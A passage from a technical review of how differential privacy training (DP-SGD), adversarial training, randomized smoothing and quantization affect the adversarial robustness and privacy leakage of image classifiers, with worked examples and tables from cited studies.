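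Xu and Chen's tests on real images are weaker evidence about the effect of privacy because they include no ordinary networks for comparison. At ε = 3 and C = 0.1, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 fell from 58% accuracy on clean images to 3% under PGD at 4/255, while LeNet on MNIST fell only from 97% to 95%. Ordinary networks without adversarial training can fail just as badly on CIFAR-10, as Bu and Zhang's accuracy-tuned model did when it scored 16% and 0%. The MNIST result depended heavily on how much of the image the digit filled. When Xu and Chen added a border and shrank the image back to its original size, with a padding ratio of 50%, clean accuracy stayed at 95% but robust accuracy dropped to 50%.

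Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found a related conflict for defences against attacks that reconstruct training images, but those defences were not DP-SGD. Neither of these 2026 studies repeats the comparison that the dispute depends on, in which private and ordinary networks are trained in full, with an equal search over C and the learning rate, and attacked both with and without gradients.

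## Why would clipping and noise change robustness?

Noise leaves small random values on weights that the task does not need, and an attacker can exploit all of them at once. Clipping changes the solution that training converges to, which can shift the decision boundary and make the model more or less robust. In 2020, Tursynbek and colleagues left the mathematical explanation of their measurements to future work. Two theories that have appeared since reach opposite conclusions, largely because one is about the noise in the weights and the other is about clipping.

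### Random weights in a linear model

A linear classifier multiplies each of d pixels by a weight and adds up the products, and the sign of the total decides the class. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to γ does most damage by moving every pixel the full distance, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by

γ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

and no permitted attack can shift it further.

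Suppose that ten of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image carry all the information about its class. A classifier gives those ten a weight of 0.1 each and the rest a weight of zero. The weights sum to 1, so an attack at γ = 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and an image that scores 0.5 is still classified correctly.

Suppose independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is now added to all 784 weights. The noise values have an average size of about 0.008, so their absolute values add up to about 6.3, and the attacker can use them to lower the score by about 0.63. Together with the ten useful weights, that is enough to push the score from 0.5 to about −0.2, which flips the answer. The same noise changes the score of the unaltered image by only about 0.09, which is 0.01 times the length of the image's pixel vector (about 9 for a typical digit). Clean accuracy can therefore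 hold while robustness collapses, because the random weights mostly cancel on an ordinary image, whereas an attacker can change each pixel in the direction that lowers the score. The effect is somewhat weaker on real digits, because an attacker cannot darken a pixel that is already black.

The gap between the noise's effect on a clean image and its effect under attack widens with the image size d. At the same brightness, the first effect grows with √d and the second with d.

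DP-SGD produces noise of this kind. After T steps at learning rate η, with m examples in each group, the noise alone has moved every weight by a random amount with standard deviation

η · σC · √T / m

With η = 0.1, σ = 1.3, C = 1 and m = 256, the accumulated noise in each weight reaches a standard deviation of 0.01 after about 390 steps if the gradients don't counteract it. For informative pixels, they do. But if a corner pixel is black in every training image, the gradient for its weight is always zero, because it is proportional to the pixel's value. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes that weight, while DP-SGD keeps adding noise to it, which an attacker can exploit by brightening the pixel.

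Reducing σ until the noise is harmless would give up the privacy guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M) during one pass of M updates over shuffled data, a worst-case attacker can tell neighbouring datasets apart with considerable success. This threshold is 0.27 for 1,000 updates and still 0.19 for a million.

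### Learned noise in a two-layer network

Xu and Chen studied how this noise affects a small neural network. Each input consists of two patches of d numbers. One holds a feature, a fixed pattern u that depends on the class, and the other holds random noise unrelated to the class. The network has h filters per class, and training changes only these filters. Each filter multiplies both patches by its weights and sets negative results to zero. The score for a class is the average over its filters.

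Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio,

F = ‖u‖ / s

where ‖u‖ is the length of the feature and s is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient, σC/m in the notation above. Their upper bound on the clean loss has one term that shrinks as training goes on, one that shrinks with more data, and one that privacy causes. The privacy term is inversely proportional to F, to the group's share of the data, and to a factor that is smaller for groups whose gradients lose more to clipping. In their synthetic data, the strongest group has a feature of length 4 and 44% of the examples, and the weakest has a feature of length 0.5 and 11%. Putting those values into the formula makes the privacy term about 13 times larger for the weakest group.

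For an attacker who may change each input number by up to γ, the bound becomes

adversarial loss ≤ clean-loss bound + O( [ T·C/h + √(Td)·s/h + √d·σ₀ ] · γ · d )

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. The bracket limits how long the weights can have grown. Clipped gradients may all push the same way, so their contribution grows with T. Noise wanders at random, so its contribution grows with √T. At a fixed privacy budget, however, longer training also requires more noise per step, with s proportional to √T, and the noise term then grows with T as well. The proof multiplies both of these terms by the learning rate, which the theorem omits.

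Xu and Chen draw two explanations from this. The first is that a robust network responds to features and ignores irrelevant patterns, but privacy noise adds irrelevant patterns to the filters. The second is that the noise makes the weights larger, and larger weights amplify whatever an attacker adds to the input. But doubling every weight in this network doubles all the class scores, with or without an attack, so the predicted classes stay the same. Larger weights therefore lower robust accuracy only if they grow faster than the correct class's lead, as they do in the linear example.

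The theorem gives an upper bound on the private network's adversarial loss. The true loss may be far lower, so the theorem does not prove that private networks are less robust than ordinary ones. The proof assumes that the attack aligns perfectly with every filter, and it uses a factor of d where √d would be enough for a per-pixel limit. At the settings of the linear example, the noise term is less than 1% of the clipped-gradient term, ignoring constants that the bound does not specify. Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected clean loss, and this bound rises with the noise. It also holds under attack, since an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, but it does not show that attacks harm a private network more than an ordinary one.

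The experiments do not close this gap either. The synthetic test compares DP-SGD at different noise levels, so it provides little evidence about clipping. Loss on clean inputs also generally rose with the noise, which may account for some of the rise in loss under attack. The tests on real images have no non-private comparison. Robustness dropped for digits shrunk by a border. This fits the theory, in which a smaller digit is a weaker feature, but smaller digits may also be easier to attack in a network trained without differential privacy.

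Related work on clean accuracy shows that results depend heavily on the assumptions. Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, split the weights of a similar network into the initial values, the learned feature, memorized noise from the training data, and the accumulated privacy noise. The privacy noise corresponds to the random weights in the linear example. Let R be the length of the feature divided by the length of the data noise, and n the number of examples. Private training learns the feature if R·n·ε and R^q·n are both large enough, where q > 2 describes the network's activation function. When the first condition is the stricter one, halving ε doubles the R that training needs.

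Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, constructed a task in which privacy noise helps. On this task, ordinary gradient descent memorizes the noise in the training data, while noisy gradient descent, stopped early, learns the feature. They support this with simulations and suggest that the added noise can act as regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training set. Their theorem about ordinary training requires the number of input dimensions to exceed the square of the number of examples. CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, doesn't meet that condition. Xu and Chen consider their own result, which covers moderate dimensions, complementary to this one. Ding and colleagues and Shi and colleagues all leave clipping out of their analyses.

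### Clipping and the position of the boundary

Bu and Zhang analysed a simpler problem in which clipping causes the change in robustness. The data are points in d dimensions from two equally common Gaussian classes. In every coordinate, the narrow class has mean −θ and standard deviation τ, and the wide class has mean +θ and standard deviation Kτ, where K > 1. The classifier adds up the coordinates and an intercept b, and the sign of the total decides the class. The weights are fixed at 1, so training changes only b, which sets the position of the boundary between the classes.

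The error rate under an attack of size γ is

½ Φ( [b/√d − √d(θ − γ)] / τ ) + ½ Φ( −[b/√d + √d(θ − γ)] / (Kτ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The attack moves both classes towards the boundary by the same distance, but that distance is K times as many standard deviations for the narrow class. The narrow class therefore needs more room under attack than it does on clean data. The next table applies the formula in one dimension, with the values that Bu and Zhang use in their plots: θ = 1, τ = 0.2 and K = 4.

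| Position of the boundary | Clean error | Error at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50, the most accurate | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| −0.36, the most robust at γ = 0.2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |

During training, examples of the wide class push b up and examples of the narrow class push it down. At the robust position, the wide class has a larger total gradient, so ordinary training moves the boundary back to the accurate position. If C is small enough to shorten every gradient to the same length, the two classes push equally and the boundary can stay where it is.

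Two theorems build on this. First, if private training ends with an intercept below the most accurate one, the private classifier is at least as robust as any other linear classifier at some attack size. Second, if the intercept lies between the most robust value for a given γ and the most accurate value, the private classifier is more robust than the most accurate one, and any intercept with better clean accuracy has worse robust accuracy. The second theorem requires γ to be below a limit, which is 0.64θ when K = 4.

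Both theorems assume a position for the boundary, so they apply equally to a non-private classifier with its boundary in the same place. The balancing argument only partly explains why private training would reach that position. If clipping gives every gradient the same length, the gradients' pushes on the boundary cancel wherever it lies, even at bad positions. The stopping point then depends on the starting point and on any gradients too short to clip. Bu and Zhang support the assumed position with a simulation at ε = 15, in which the boundary settled close to the best position for γ = 0.075.

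They leave out the noise because it averages to zero. It could do little harm in their model anyway, because it would affect only the intercept b, which no input multiplies, so an attack shifts the total by γ·d whatever the value of b. The damage in the linear example comes from noise on hundreds of weights, which their model omits. Xu and Chen treat clipping as a limit on how fast weights grow and features form, and do not consider whether it could improve the position of the boundary. Both theories can therefore be right, each about the part of DP-SGD that it isolates.

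The measurements fit this division fairly well. In Boenisch and colleagues' tests, most of the damage came from large noise, not from clipping. Bu and Zhang got their best results by training only the last layer, which puts noise on far fewer weights than training the whole network. They say a theory for training all parameters would be challenging to develop.

### Slow convergence

Clipping and noise also slow training down, and a tight privacy budget can force it to stop early. *Augment then Smooth* argues that a model that hasn't finished training has large gradients at test points, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. In the linear example, such a model might score an image at 0.2 instead of 0.5, so a smaller attack would flip the answer. The paper also reports that the model's output changes more slowly around inputs with larger certified distances, which is consistent with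 this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Training for longer may not solve the problem. Suppose three examples have gradients of −1, −1 and 2 for some weight. These sum to zero, so ordinary training leaves the weight unchanged. With a clipping limit of C = 1, the third gradient shrinks to 1, the sum becomes −1, and training moves the weight away from its best value. Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, proved that training with a fixed clipping limit converges to a neighbourhood of the best solution, with a trade-off between the size of that neighbourhood and the privacy noise. Bu and Zhang rely on the same shift in where training settles, which happens to be in a helpful direction in their two-class problem.

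The private models in their learning-rate sweep were most robust at intermediate rates. Training may not have finished at the lowest rates, and noise builds up fastest at the highest, which together could explain this pattern. But ordinary models also lost robustness at high rates, so noise explains at most part of the private models' decline there.

### Does private training find sharper solutions?

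Sharpness is the curvature of the training loss in the direction of weight change where it curves most. It matters for private training because noise keeps displacing the weights. If the curvature is λ, a displacement of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by about ½ · λ · 0.1², which is 0.01 for λ = 2 and 1 for λ = 200.

*DPlis* (2021) illustrates this with a toy loss that has a flat minimum and a sharp one, both close to zero. In 100 runs, DP-SGD sometimes ended near the flat minimum and sometimes near the sharp one, and in 1,000 runs the final losses had a long tail of high values. *Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2023) addresses the problem by having clients use sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient after a small shift of the weights. Its plots show flatter minima and more resistance to privacy noise than private federated averaging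 achieves. In that paper, "robustness" means resistance to noise in the weights, not to altered inputs.

Flatness in the weights and robustness to altered inputs are loosely related. If the first layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, adding u to the input changes the result by Wu. Adding Wuxᵀ/‖x‖² to W, a change of size ‖Wu‖/‖x‖, would have the same effect on that input. A loss that is flat in the weights therefore offers some protection against altered inputs, but less when W is large. Sharpness is also averaged over the training set, so low sharpness doesn't guarantee robustness on any particular image.

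It is also unclear whether DP-SGD makes solutions sharper. Hussain and Fang (2025), in *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the whole set at every step. In ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay near that value, because steps overshoot in any direction with curvature above it. Private training usually kept sharpness lower, and more noise reduced it further. At the largest learning rate, however, sharpness under private gradient descent settled above 2/η for ε = 32 and 64, and close to it for ε = 16.

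Hussain and Fang suggest that private training may only delay the rise in sharpness, so longer training could still produce the sharp solutions that others have reported. At the smaller learning rates, most of their private runs were still changing slowly when they ended after 5,000 passes. The study was a course project with one clipping limit and weak privacy guarantees, and it included no adversarial attacks. Sharpness may therefore link DP-SGD to robustness, but the evidence does not yet show whether the effect helps or harms robustness.

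### The limits of public pretraining

Starting from a network pretrained on public data should reduce the harm from noise. The loss starts lower, so private training needs fewer noisy steps. But this depends on how well the public data match the private data. Xu and Chen model a mismatch by rotating the features through an angle. The first class's new feature is then

u₁′ = cos(angle) · u₁ + sin(angle) · u₂

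At 0°, the first class activates only its own pretrained filters. At 45°, it activates both classes' filters equally, and beyond that it activates the wrong set more strongly. The bound on the loss after private fine-tuning rises with the angle, and if the mismatch is large enough, pretraining can be worse than starting from scratch.

To test this, they pretrained networks on upright images and fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5° and 43% at 45°. A smaller convolutional network's accuracy fell from 70% to 59% and 51% at the same angles. They did not report results for non-private fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from privacy and how much from the difficulty of adapting to rotated images.

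Bu and Zhang's pretraining data suited their task, since ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist of everyday photographs. Hospitals fine-tuning the same network on scans might benefit less from the pretraining. Xu and Chen measured only clean accuracy in the rotation experiment, so we don't yet know how much such a mismatch would reduce robustness.

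## Can a model be trained adversarially and privately at once?

Adversarial training can be used within DP-SGD without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as each adversarial example depends on only one record and on weights that are already private. But the combination reduces robustness. In the experiments below, private models trained adversarially scored 3 to 30 points lower under per-pixel attacks than non-private ones. Combining the two also takes far more computation than ordinary training. Developers may still want both, because adversarial training alone can expose the training data.

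### What adversarial training reveals about its data

The simplest membership inference attack uses a model's confidence to guess whether a record was in its training set, since models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran such attacks on models trained with six defences and found that all six made membership easier to infer. Three of these defences train on adversarial examples, and the other three minimise provable bounds on the worst-case loss.

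The attacker's advantage is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%, so an attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 20%. Compared with an undefended model, the defences raised this advantage by a factor of up to 4.5 on a set of face photographs, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Fashion-MNIST.

Song and colleagues attribute the leak to the adversarial training objective. Ordinary training rewards the right answer at each training image, whereas adversarial training rewards it everywhere in a small region around the image. A network can achieve this by bending its decision boundary around individual training images, which gives each of them more influence but does little for images it has never seen. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 99% of training images and 87% of test images, against 100% and 95% for an ordinary one. The wider gap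 makes training images easier to distinguish from test images. Song and colleagues also designed attacks that alter the candidate image and then check how well the model's prediction withstands the change. These were more accurate than attacks using the unaltered image.

He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, connect the leak to the length of the gradients. They divide the length of the largest gradient in adversarial training by that of the largest in ordinary training, and prove that the bounds on ε and δ grow with this ratio. Their proof treats the randomness of choosing small batches as if it were Laplace noise, so the result explains a trend but doesn't guarantee privacy. DP-SGD keeps longer gradients from weakening privacy by clipping every gradient to the same limit. Because adversarial training produces longer gradients,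 clipping shortens them more, which reduces accuracy instead.

Later work shows that the leak depends on overfitting. In *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) trained small convolutional networks for 200 passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network leaked more than the undefended one after about 100 passes, when its training accuracy kept rising but its test accuracy did not. On Fashion-MNIST, it leaked less because the undefended network had overfitted more. Stopping adversarial training early may therefore reduce the leak, but it gives no guarantee.

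A robust model can also leak information through model inversion, in which an attacker with the model's weights reconstructs what a class looks like. In a face-recognition network each class is a person, so the attack produces a portrait of that person. (Papers abbreviate both membership inference and model inversion as MIA.) Torp and colleagues studied 18 defended and undefended networks and found that robust accuracy at very small attack sizes predicted almost all the variation in how often the portraits were recognizable. Each percentage-point reduction in that rate was associated with about 0.3 points less robust accuracy at an attack size of γ = 0.0025, or 0.6/255.

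To test whether this link was causal, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They rewarded networks for giving the attacker's label to altered images, which makes the networks rely on patterns that people cannot see. In an experiment with ten networks, half of them trained this way, the reversed training cut the reconstruction rate from 84% to 6.5%. Memorization did not cause the leak. Networks that had memorized randomly labelled faces resisted inversion, presumably because a random mix of faces has no common appearance to reconstruct.

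A privacy guarantee for each photograph does not prevent inversion, because the model can still learn a person's face from hundreds of photographs. Protecting the face requires a guarantee that covers everything the person contributed. It is less certain how much adversarial training worsens inversion, because none of the 18 networks had any robust accuracy at 8/255.

### Accounting for an adversarial example

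Private adversarial training adds one step to DP-SGD. For each record (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the batch, it first runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights to get an altered input xᵢ′, then computes the gradient at xᵢ′ instead of xᵢ. The clipping and noise steps are unchanged.

The attack can run without noise and still preserve the privacy guarantee, because the only private data it uses directly are those of record i, and these affect the update only through one gradient of length at most C. Adding or removing the record therefore still changes the sum by at most C, so the same noise is sufficient. The current weights carry information about other records, but the privacy budget already accounts for the earlier training steps that introduced it. DP-SGD accounting allows each training step to depend on the outputs of earlier ones, so σ, ε and δ stay the same however many steps the attack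 takes.

The limit on each record's contribution protects the data. Thakkar and colleagues instead credit the post-processing property, but that property covers changes to an algorithm's output, and the attack changes its input. They also repeat a worry from reviewers of an earlier method that the many adversarial versions of one record used in training might together reveal more than the guarantee allows. But ordinary DP-SGD also uses each record many times, and its accounting adds up the privacy loss from every use, which doesn't increase if the image changes between uses.

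Several altered copies in the same step need more care. Suppose C = 1 and an original image and three copies all have the gradient (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A program that clips and adds them as four separate records lets one person's image move the sum by (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. In general the limit becomes 4C, so noise of scale σC gives only the protection that σ/4 would normally give. Averaging the four gradients first gives (0.6, 0.8) again, and clipping that average keeps the limit at C. For K copies plus the original, the record's contribution is

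clip to length C of [ (g⁰ + g¹ + … + gᴷ) / (K + 1) ]

where g⁰ is the gradient at the original and the others are the gradients at the copies. *Augment then Smooth* uses this rule for random and adversarial copies alike.

The argument fails when other private records influence record i's adversarial example or gradient. Batch normalization, which DP-SGD already rules out, can cause this. In a group of 256, removing one record could change the other 255 clipped gradients by up to 2C each, so the sum could move by as much as 511C. The same problem arises when a single perturbation is optimized for a whole batch, or when the attack uses a second model trained on the private data without noise. Publishing the adversarial examples or sharing them between clients also breaks the protection, because an image whose pixel values have changed by at most 8/255 is still recognizable as the private image.

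Client-level privacy places fewer restrictions on local training. If a client's whole update is clipped to length C, that client can change the total by at most C, however it trains on its own data. It can therefore use batch normalization and attacks on whole batches. The only information it may use from other clients is the global model, which the noise already protects.

A separate problem affects DP-SGD with or without adversarial training. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that many programs divide the noisy sum by the number of records drawn, while the privacy proof covers only the undivided sum. If a record's presence raises that number from 256 to 257, it also shrinks the noise by 0.4%. This difference is too small to detect from one weight, but an observer who knew the other records could start to detect it from roughly 33,000. In audits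 of four methods, Wang and colleagues measured more leakage than the stated guarantees allow. The update rule in *Augment then Smooth* divides by the number of records drawn. Dividing by a constant chosen independently of the private data avoids the problem.

### StoBatch and DP-Adv

StoBatch, the method introduced in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020), protects the data by adding noise to the training images and to the first hidden layer. It builds adversarial examples only from the noisy images. It also replaces the loss with a polynomial approximation and adds noise to the terms that depend on the labels. Each record stays in one fixed batch and keeps the same noise throughout, so further training does not use more of the privacy budget.

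As printed, the algorithm draws one noise vector and adds it to every image. Anyone who knew one original image and its noisy version could subtract one from the other to recover the noise, then remove it from the remaining images. The noisy images can therefore be private only if the algorithm draws new noise for each one.

On MNIST with ε = 0.2, Phan and colleagues report 82.7% accuracy under attack, against 41.6% for SecureSGD, an earlier method that combines DP-SGD with certified robustness. They scale pixels from −1 to 1, so the attack size of 0.2 equals 0.1 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. On CIFAR-10, their method, StoBatch, averaged 45.3% accuracy under attack and 42.6% certified accuracy across attack sizes from 0.05 to 0.5 and up to 2,000 attack steps.

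The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to accept without an independent check. In a related test, accuracy fell by less than five points on average as the attack grew from 0.05 to 0.5 (about 64/255 on the usual scale). Larger attacks should succeed much more often, so the small drop may reflect gradient masking, which random noise inside a network is known to cause. Valid certificates would rule out masking, but they would also mean that StoBatch is far more robust than the non-private models discussed below. In a later comparison of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, *Augment then Smooth* ranks SecureSGD, not StoBatch, as the second-best earlier method. That comparison measured the overall length of the change to the image, so it doesn't directly contradict the per-pixel results.

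In 2021, Bu, Li and Zhao proposed DP-Adv, a simpler method that replaces each training image with one adversarial example and then runs DP-SGD. Thakkar and colleagues compared it with adversarial training alone and DP-SGD alone, using PGD with 10 to 25 steps.

| Dataset | ε | γ | Private only: clean | Adversarial only: clean | Adversarial only: robust | Both: clean | Both: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
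| MNIST | 1 | 0.25 | 94.7% | 99.1% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.15 | 81.9% | 85.7% | 76.7% | 72.5% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | 54.6% | 66.0% | 33.7% | 43.1% | 24.4% |

On MNIST, adding adversarial training to DP-SGD did not reduce clean accuracy, but the model's robust accuracy was 21 points lower than that of a model trained adversarially without privacy. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 9 points, but the non-private model's robust accuracy was also lower than on MNIST. The table gives no robust accuracy for DP-SGD alone, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training helped the private models.

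Thakkar and colleagues also tested membership inference on DP-Adv. The attack was right about half the time, no better than guessing, and 50% to 52% of the time when run on each CIFAR-10 class separately. They take this as evidence that DP-Adv is as private as DP-SGD. However, the class-by-class test does not address the reviewers' concern about many versions of one record. An average accuracy of 50% could also hide a few badly exposed records. The limit on each record's contribution is stronger evidence of privacy because it covers every record and every attack.

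### How much robustness does privacy cost?

Bu and Zhang achieved the highest robust accuracies for the combination by privately training a last layer on frozen features from a network pretrained on public images. Among naturally trained models, the private ones withstood large attacks better than the non-private one, but after adversarial training the non-private model did better. The models below were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 2/255, then attacked with 20-step PGD at several perturbation sizes.

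| Attack size γ | Private, ε = 2 | Private, ε = 8 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| 2/255 | 83.8% | 86.1% | 89.1% |
| 4/255 | 75.6% | 78.6% | 83.1% |
| 8/255 | 53.6% | 57.8% | 67.0% |
| 16/255 | 8.1% | 11.3% | 20.7% |

At ε = 2, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 5 points under attacks of the size used in training, 7.5 points at 4/255 and 13 points at 8/255. Relaxing ε from 2 to 8 recovered 4 of those 13 points. The noise added at ε = 2 therefore explains only part of the loss, and clipping may contribute to the rest.

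At 8/255, adversarial training raised the private model's robust accuracy to 53.6%, from 39.6% for the best naturally trained model at the same ε. The non-private model gained far more, rising from 8.1% to 67.0%. Private training and adversarial training evidently provide some of the same protection, so their gains are not additive.

The results were different when the attacker was limited by the overall length of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. For this attack, the adversarially trained models were trained against changes of length 0.25.

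| Length of change | Private, ε = 2: natural | Private, ε = 2: adversarial | Non-private: natural | Non-private: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.1% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 85.2% |
| 0.5 | 72.0% | 70.5% | 63.3% | 71.2% |
| 1.0 | 46.3% | 38.6% | 33.3% | 39.7% |

Under attacks of length 0.5, the two adversarially trained models were less than one point apart in robust accuracy, so robustness survived by that measure. But adversarial training didn't help the private model at that length, since the naturally trained private model did slightly better. At length 1.0, adversarial training lowered the private model's robust accuracy by almost 8 points. A developer with these frozen features could have skipped adversarial training and lost very little robustness to attacks of this kind.

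The frozen features limit how far these results generalize. Adversarial training changed only the last layer, yet the non-private model scored 67.0% at 8/255, surprisingly higher than the 53.5% scored by a ResNet50 trained against attacks of that size. Repeating the test with an attack that uses no gradients would show whether the high scores are real. Thakkar and colleagues' much lower scores are a safer guide for small networks trained from scratch.

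### Certified robustness through smoothing

*Augment then Smooth* combines DP-SGD with randomized smoothing in a method called DP-CERT. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it, which gives proofs of robustness that hold with high statistical confidence. During training, DP-CERT makes one or two altered copies of each image, using either Gaussian noise or an adversarial attack, and averages their gradients with the original's before clipping. Smoothing at prediction time uses no private training data, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

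Let ν be the standard deviation of the smoothing noise, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers over the noisy copies. No change shorter than

r = (ν / 2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With ν = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

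r = 0.125 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

An attacker who moves the image by r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. A shift of 0.32 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, which in the worst case lowers the leading answer's probability from 90% to 50%. With any smaller shift, it remains the most likely answer. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 0.32 spread evenly over all 3,072 values is about 1.5/255 per value, so the certificate covers a much smaller per-pixel attack than the usual 8/255.

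Doubling ν would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to classify. Training on noisy copies helps because the network has to be accurate on noisy images. The next table gives certified accuracy at distance 0.25 with ν = 0.25. The private models all have ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The CIFAR-10 network was pretrained on public data, and the other two were trained from scratch.

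| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
| DP-SGD with Gaussian copies | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| DP-SGD with adversarial copies | 96.0% | 75.9% | 44.3% |

The copies raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 40 points and lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to about 88%. Random and adversarial copies gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian copies scored 35.5% and adversarial copies 31.9% at ν = 0.5, and 25.4% and 21.0% at ν = 1. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial copies clearly helped in non-private training. The table has no non-private model trained on copies, so it does not show how much DP-SGD reduces certified accuracy.

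DP-CERT also beat three earlier private methods on CIFAR-10, with up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the best of them. The results for the earlier methods came from another paper, which used a different pretrained network, so part of the difference may be due to the network.

To explain why copies help, *Augment then Smooth* measures how sharply the network responds near each image. This measure, the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest change in the network's internal features divided by the largest change to any pixel that produced it. If the features change by 3 in total when no pixel changes by more than 0.1, the ratio is 30. Copies reduced the number of images with large constants, and such images tend to have short certified distances. Among the private models, the constant tracked certified distance more closely than the length of the loss gradient or the curvature of the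 loss did.

Gradient length alone could be a misleading measure of robustness. Of the four DP-CERT variants, the one that penalized different predictions on an image and its noisy copies had the longest gradients but the smallest Lipschitz constants, and its certified accuracy was about the same as the others'. With plain DP-SGD on MNIST, the images fell into two groups, a large one with short gradients and a smaller one with very long gradients. Clipping is a likely reason, because it reduces the influence of rare, difficult examples, so the network never learns them well. An average over all images would hide the vulnerable group with long gradients.

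### The cost in computation

Repeated attack steps use no privacy budget, but each needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. With ten PGD steps, each record requires eleven forward-backward passes per update instead of one. Training on two adversarial copies and the original requires 23, of which twenty build the copies and three compute the training gradients.

DP-SGD increases memory use because it must clip each record's gradient separately. For a ResNet18 with 11 million weights, one gradient in 32-bit numbers takes 44 MB. Storing 256 of them at once takes about 11 GB, whereas ordinary training needs only their average. The attack steps don't need this extra memory, because they use gradients with respect to the pixels, not the weights.

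Large experiments can take impractically long. Phan and colleagues estimated that StoBatch would need more than 30 days for 600 passes over CIFAR-10 with 200 attack steps per example. Spreading the work over four GPUs and processing several batches at once cut this to about three days.

Training on copies of images with Gaussian noise avoids the attack steps. *Augment then Smooth* recommends these copies over adversarial ones for private training, and found that using more copies per image barely changed certified accuracy. However, smoothing moves some of the computation to prediction. The certificates in the paper's experiments used 10,000 noisy copies of every test image.

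## Are quantized models easier or harder to fool?

A network trained without adversarial defence is usually about as easy to fool after quantization as before, if the attacker accounts for the rounding. Early tests suggested larger effects in both directions. In some, low-precision activations made a network easier to fool. In others, 1-bit networks and 8-bit models on microcontrollers withstood attacks that defeated their full-precision counterparts, but most of these gains appeared because the rounding had disabled the attacks.

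### How rounding erases or enlarges a change

A 4-bit grid from 0 to 1 has 16 levels, spaced 1/15 or 17/255 apart. Suppose a value sits exactly on a level and an attacker moves it by 8/255, the usual size of change. That is less than half a step (8.5/255), so rounding returns the value to its level. With 5 bits the step is about 8.2/255, and the same change moves the value by one level. With 8 bits it moves the value by eight levels. On this range, rounding can therefore reliably erase a change of this size only at 4 bits or fewer.

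Even at 4 bits, the result depends on where the value starts. A value of 8/255 rounds down to 0. If the attacker raises it to 16/255, it rounds up to 17/255, so rounding turns a change of 8/255 into one of 17/255. If values were spread evenly between the levels, the attack would push 8 in every 17 of them across a midpoint. The average change would stay the same, but it would come from fewer, larger jumps, and the overall (L2) length of the perturbation would grow by about 46%.

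In a deeper network, rounding is less likely to erase a small change to the input. If ten layers each enlarge the change by a factor of 1.2, it grows about 6.2 times, from 8/255 to 50/255. That is nearly three 4-bit steps, too much for rounding to remove. Rounding after every layer would remove some of the change early, but a network has thousands of activations, and some always lie near the midpoint between two rounding levels, where a small change can survive and keep growing.

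Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, called this growth "error amplification" and measured it on CIFAR-10. Rounding first-layer activations to 3 bits brought the activations for clean and attacked images closer together for attacks up to about 3/255, but pushed them further apart for larger attacks. In a second network, VGG-16, the relative difference between clean and attacked activations grew from layer to layer, and it grew faster with fewer bits.

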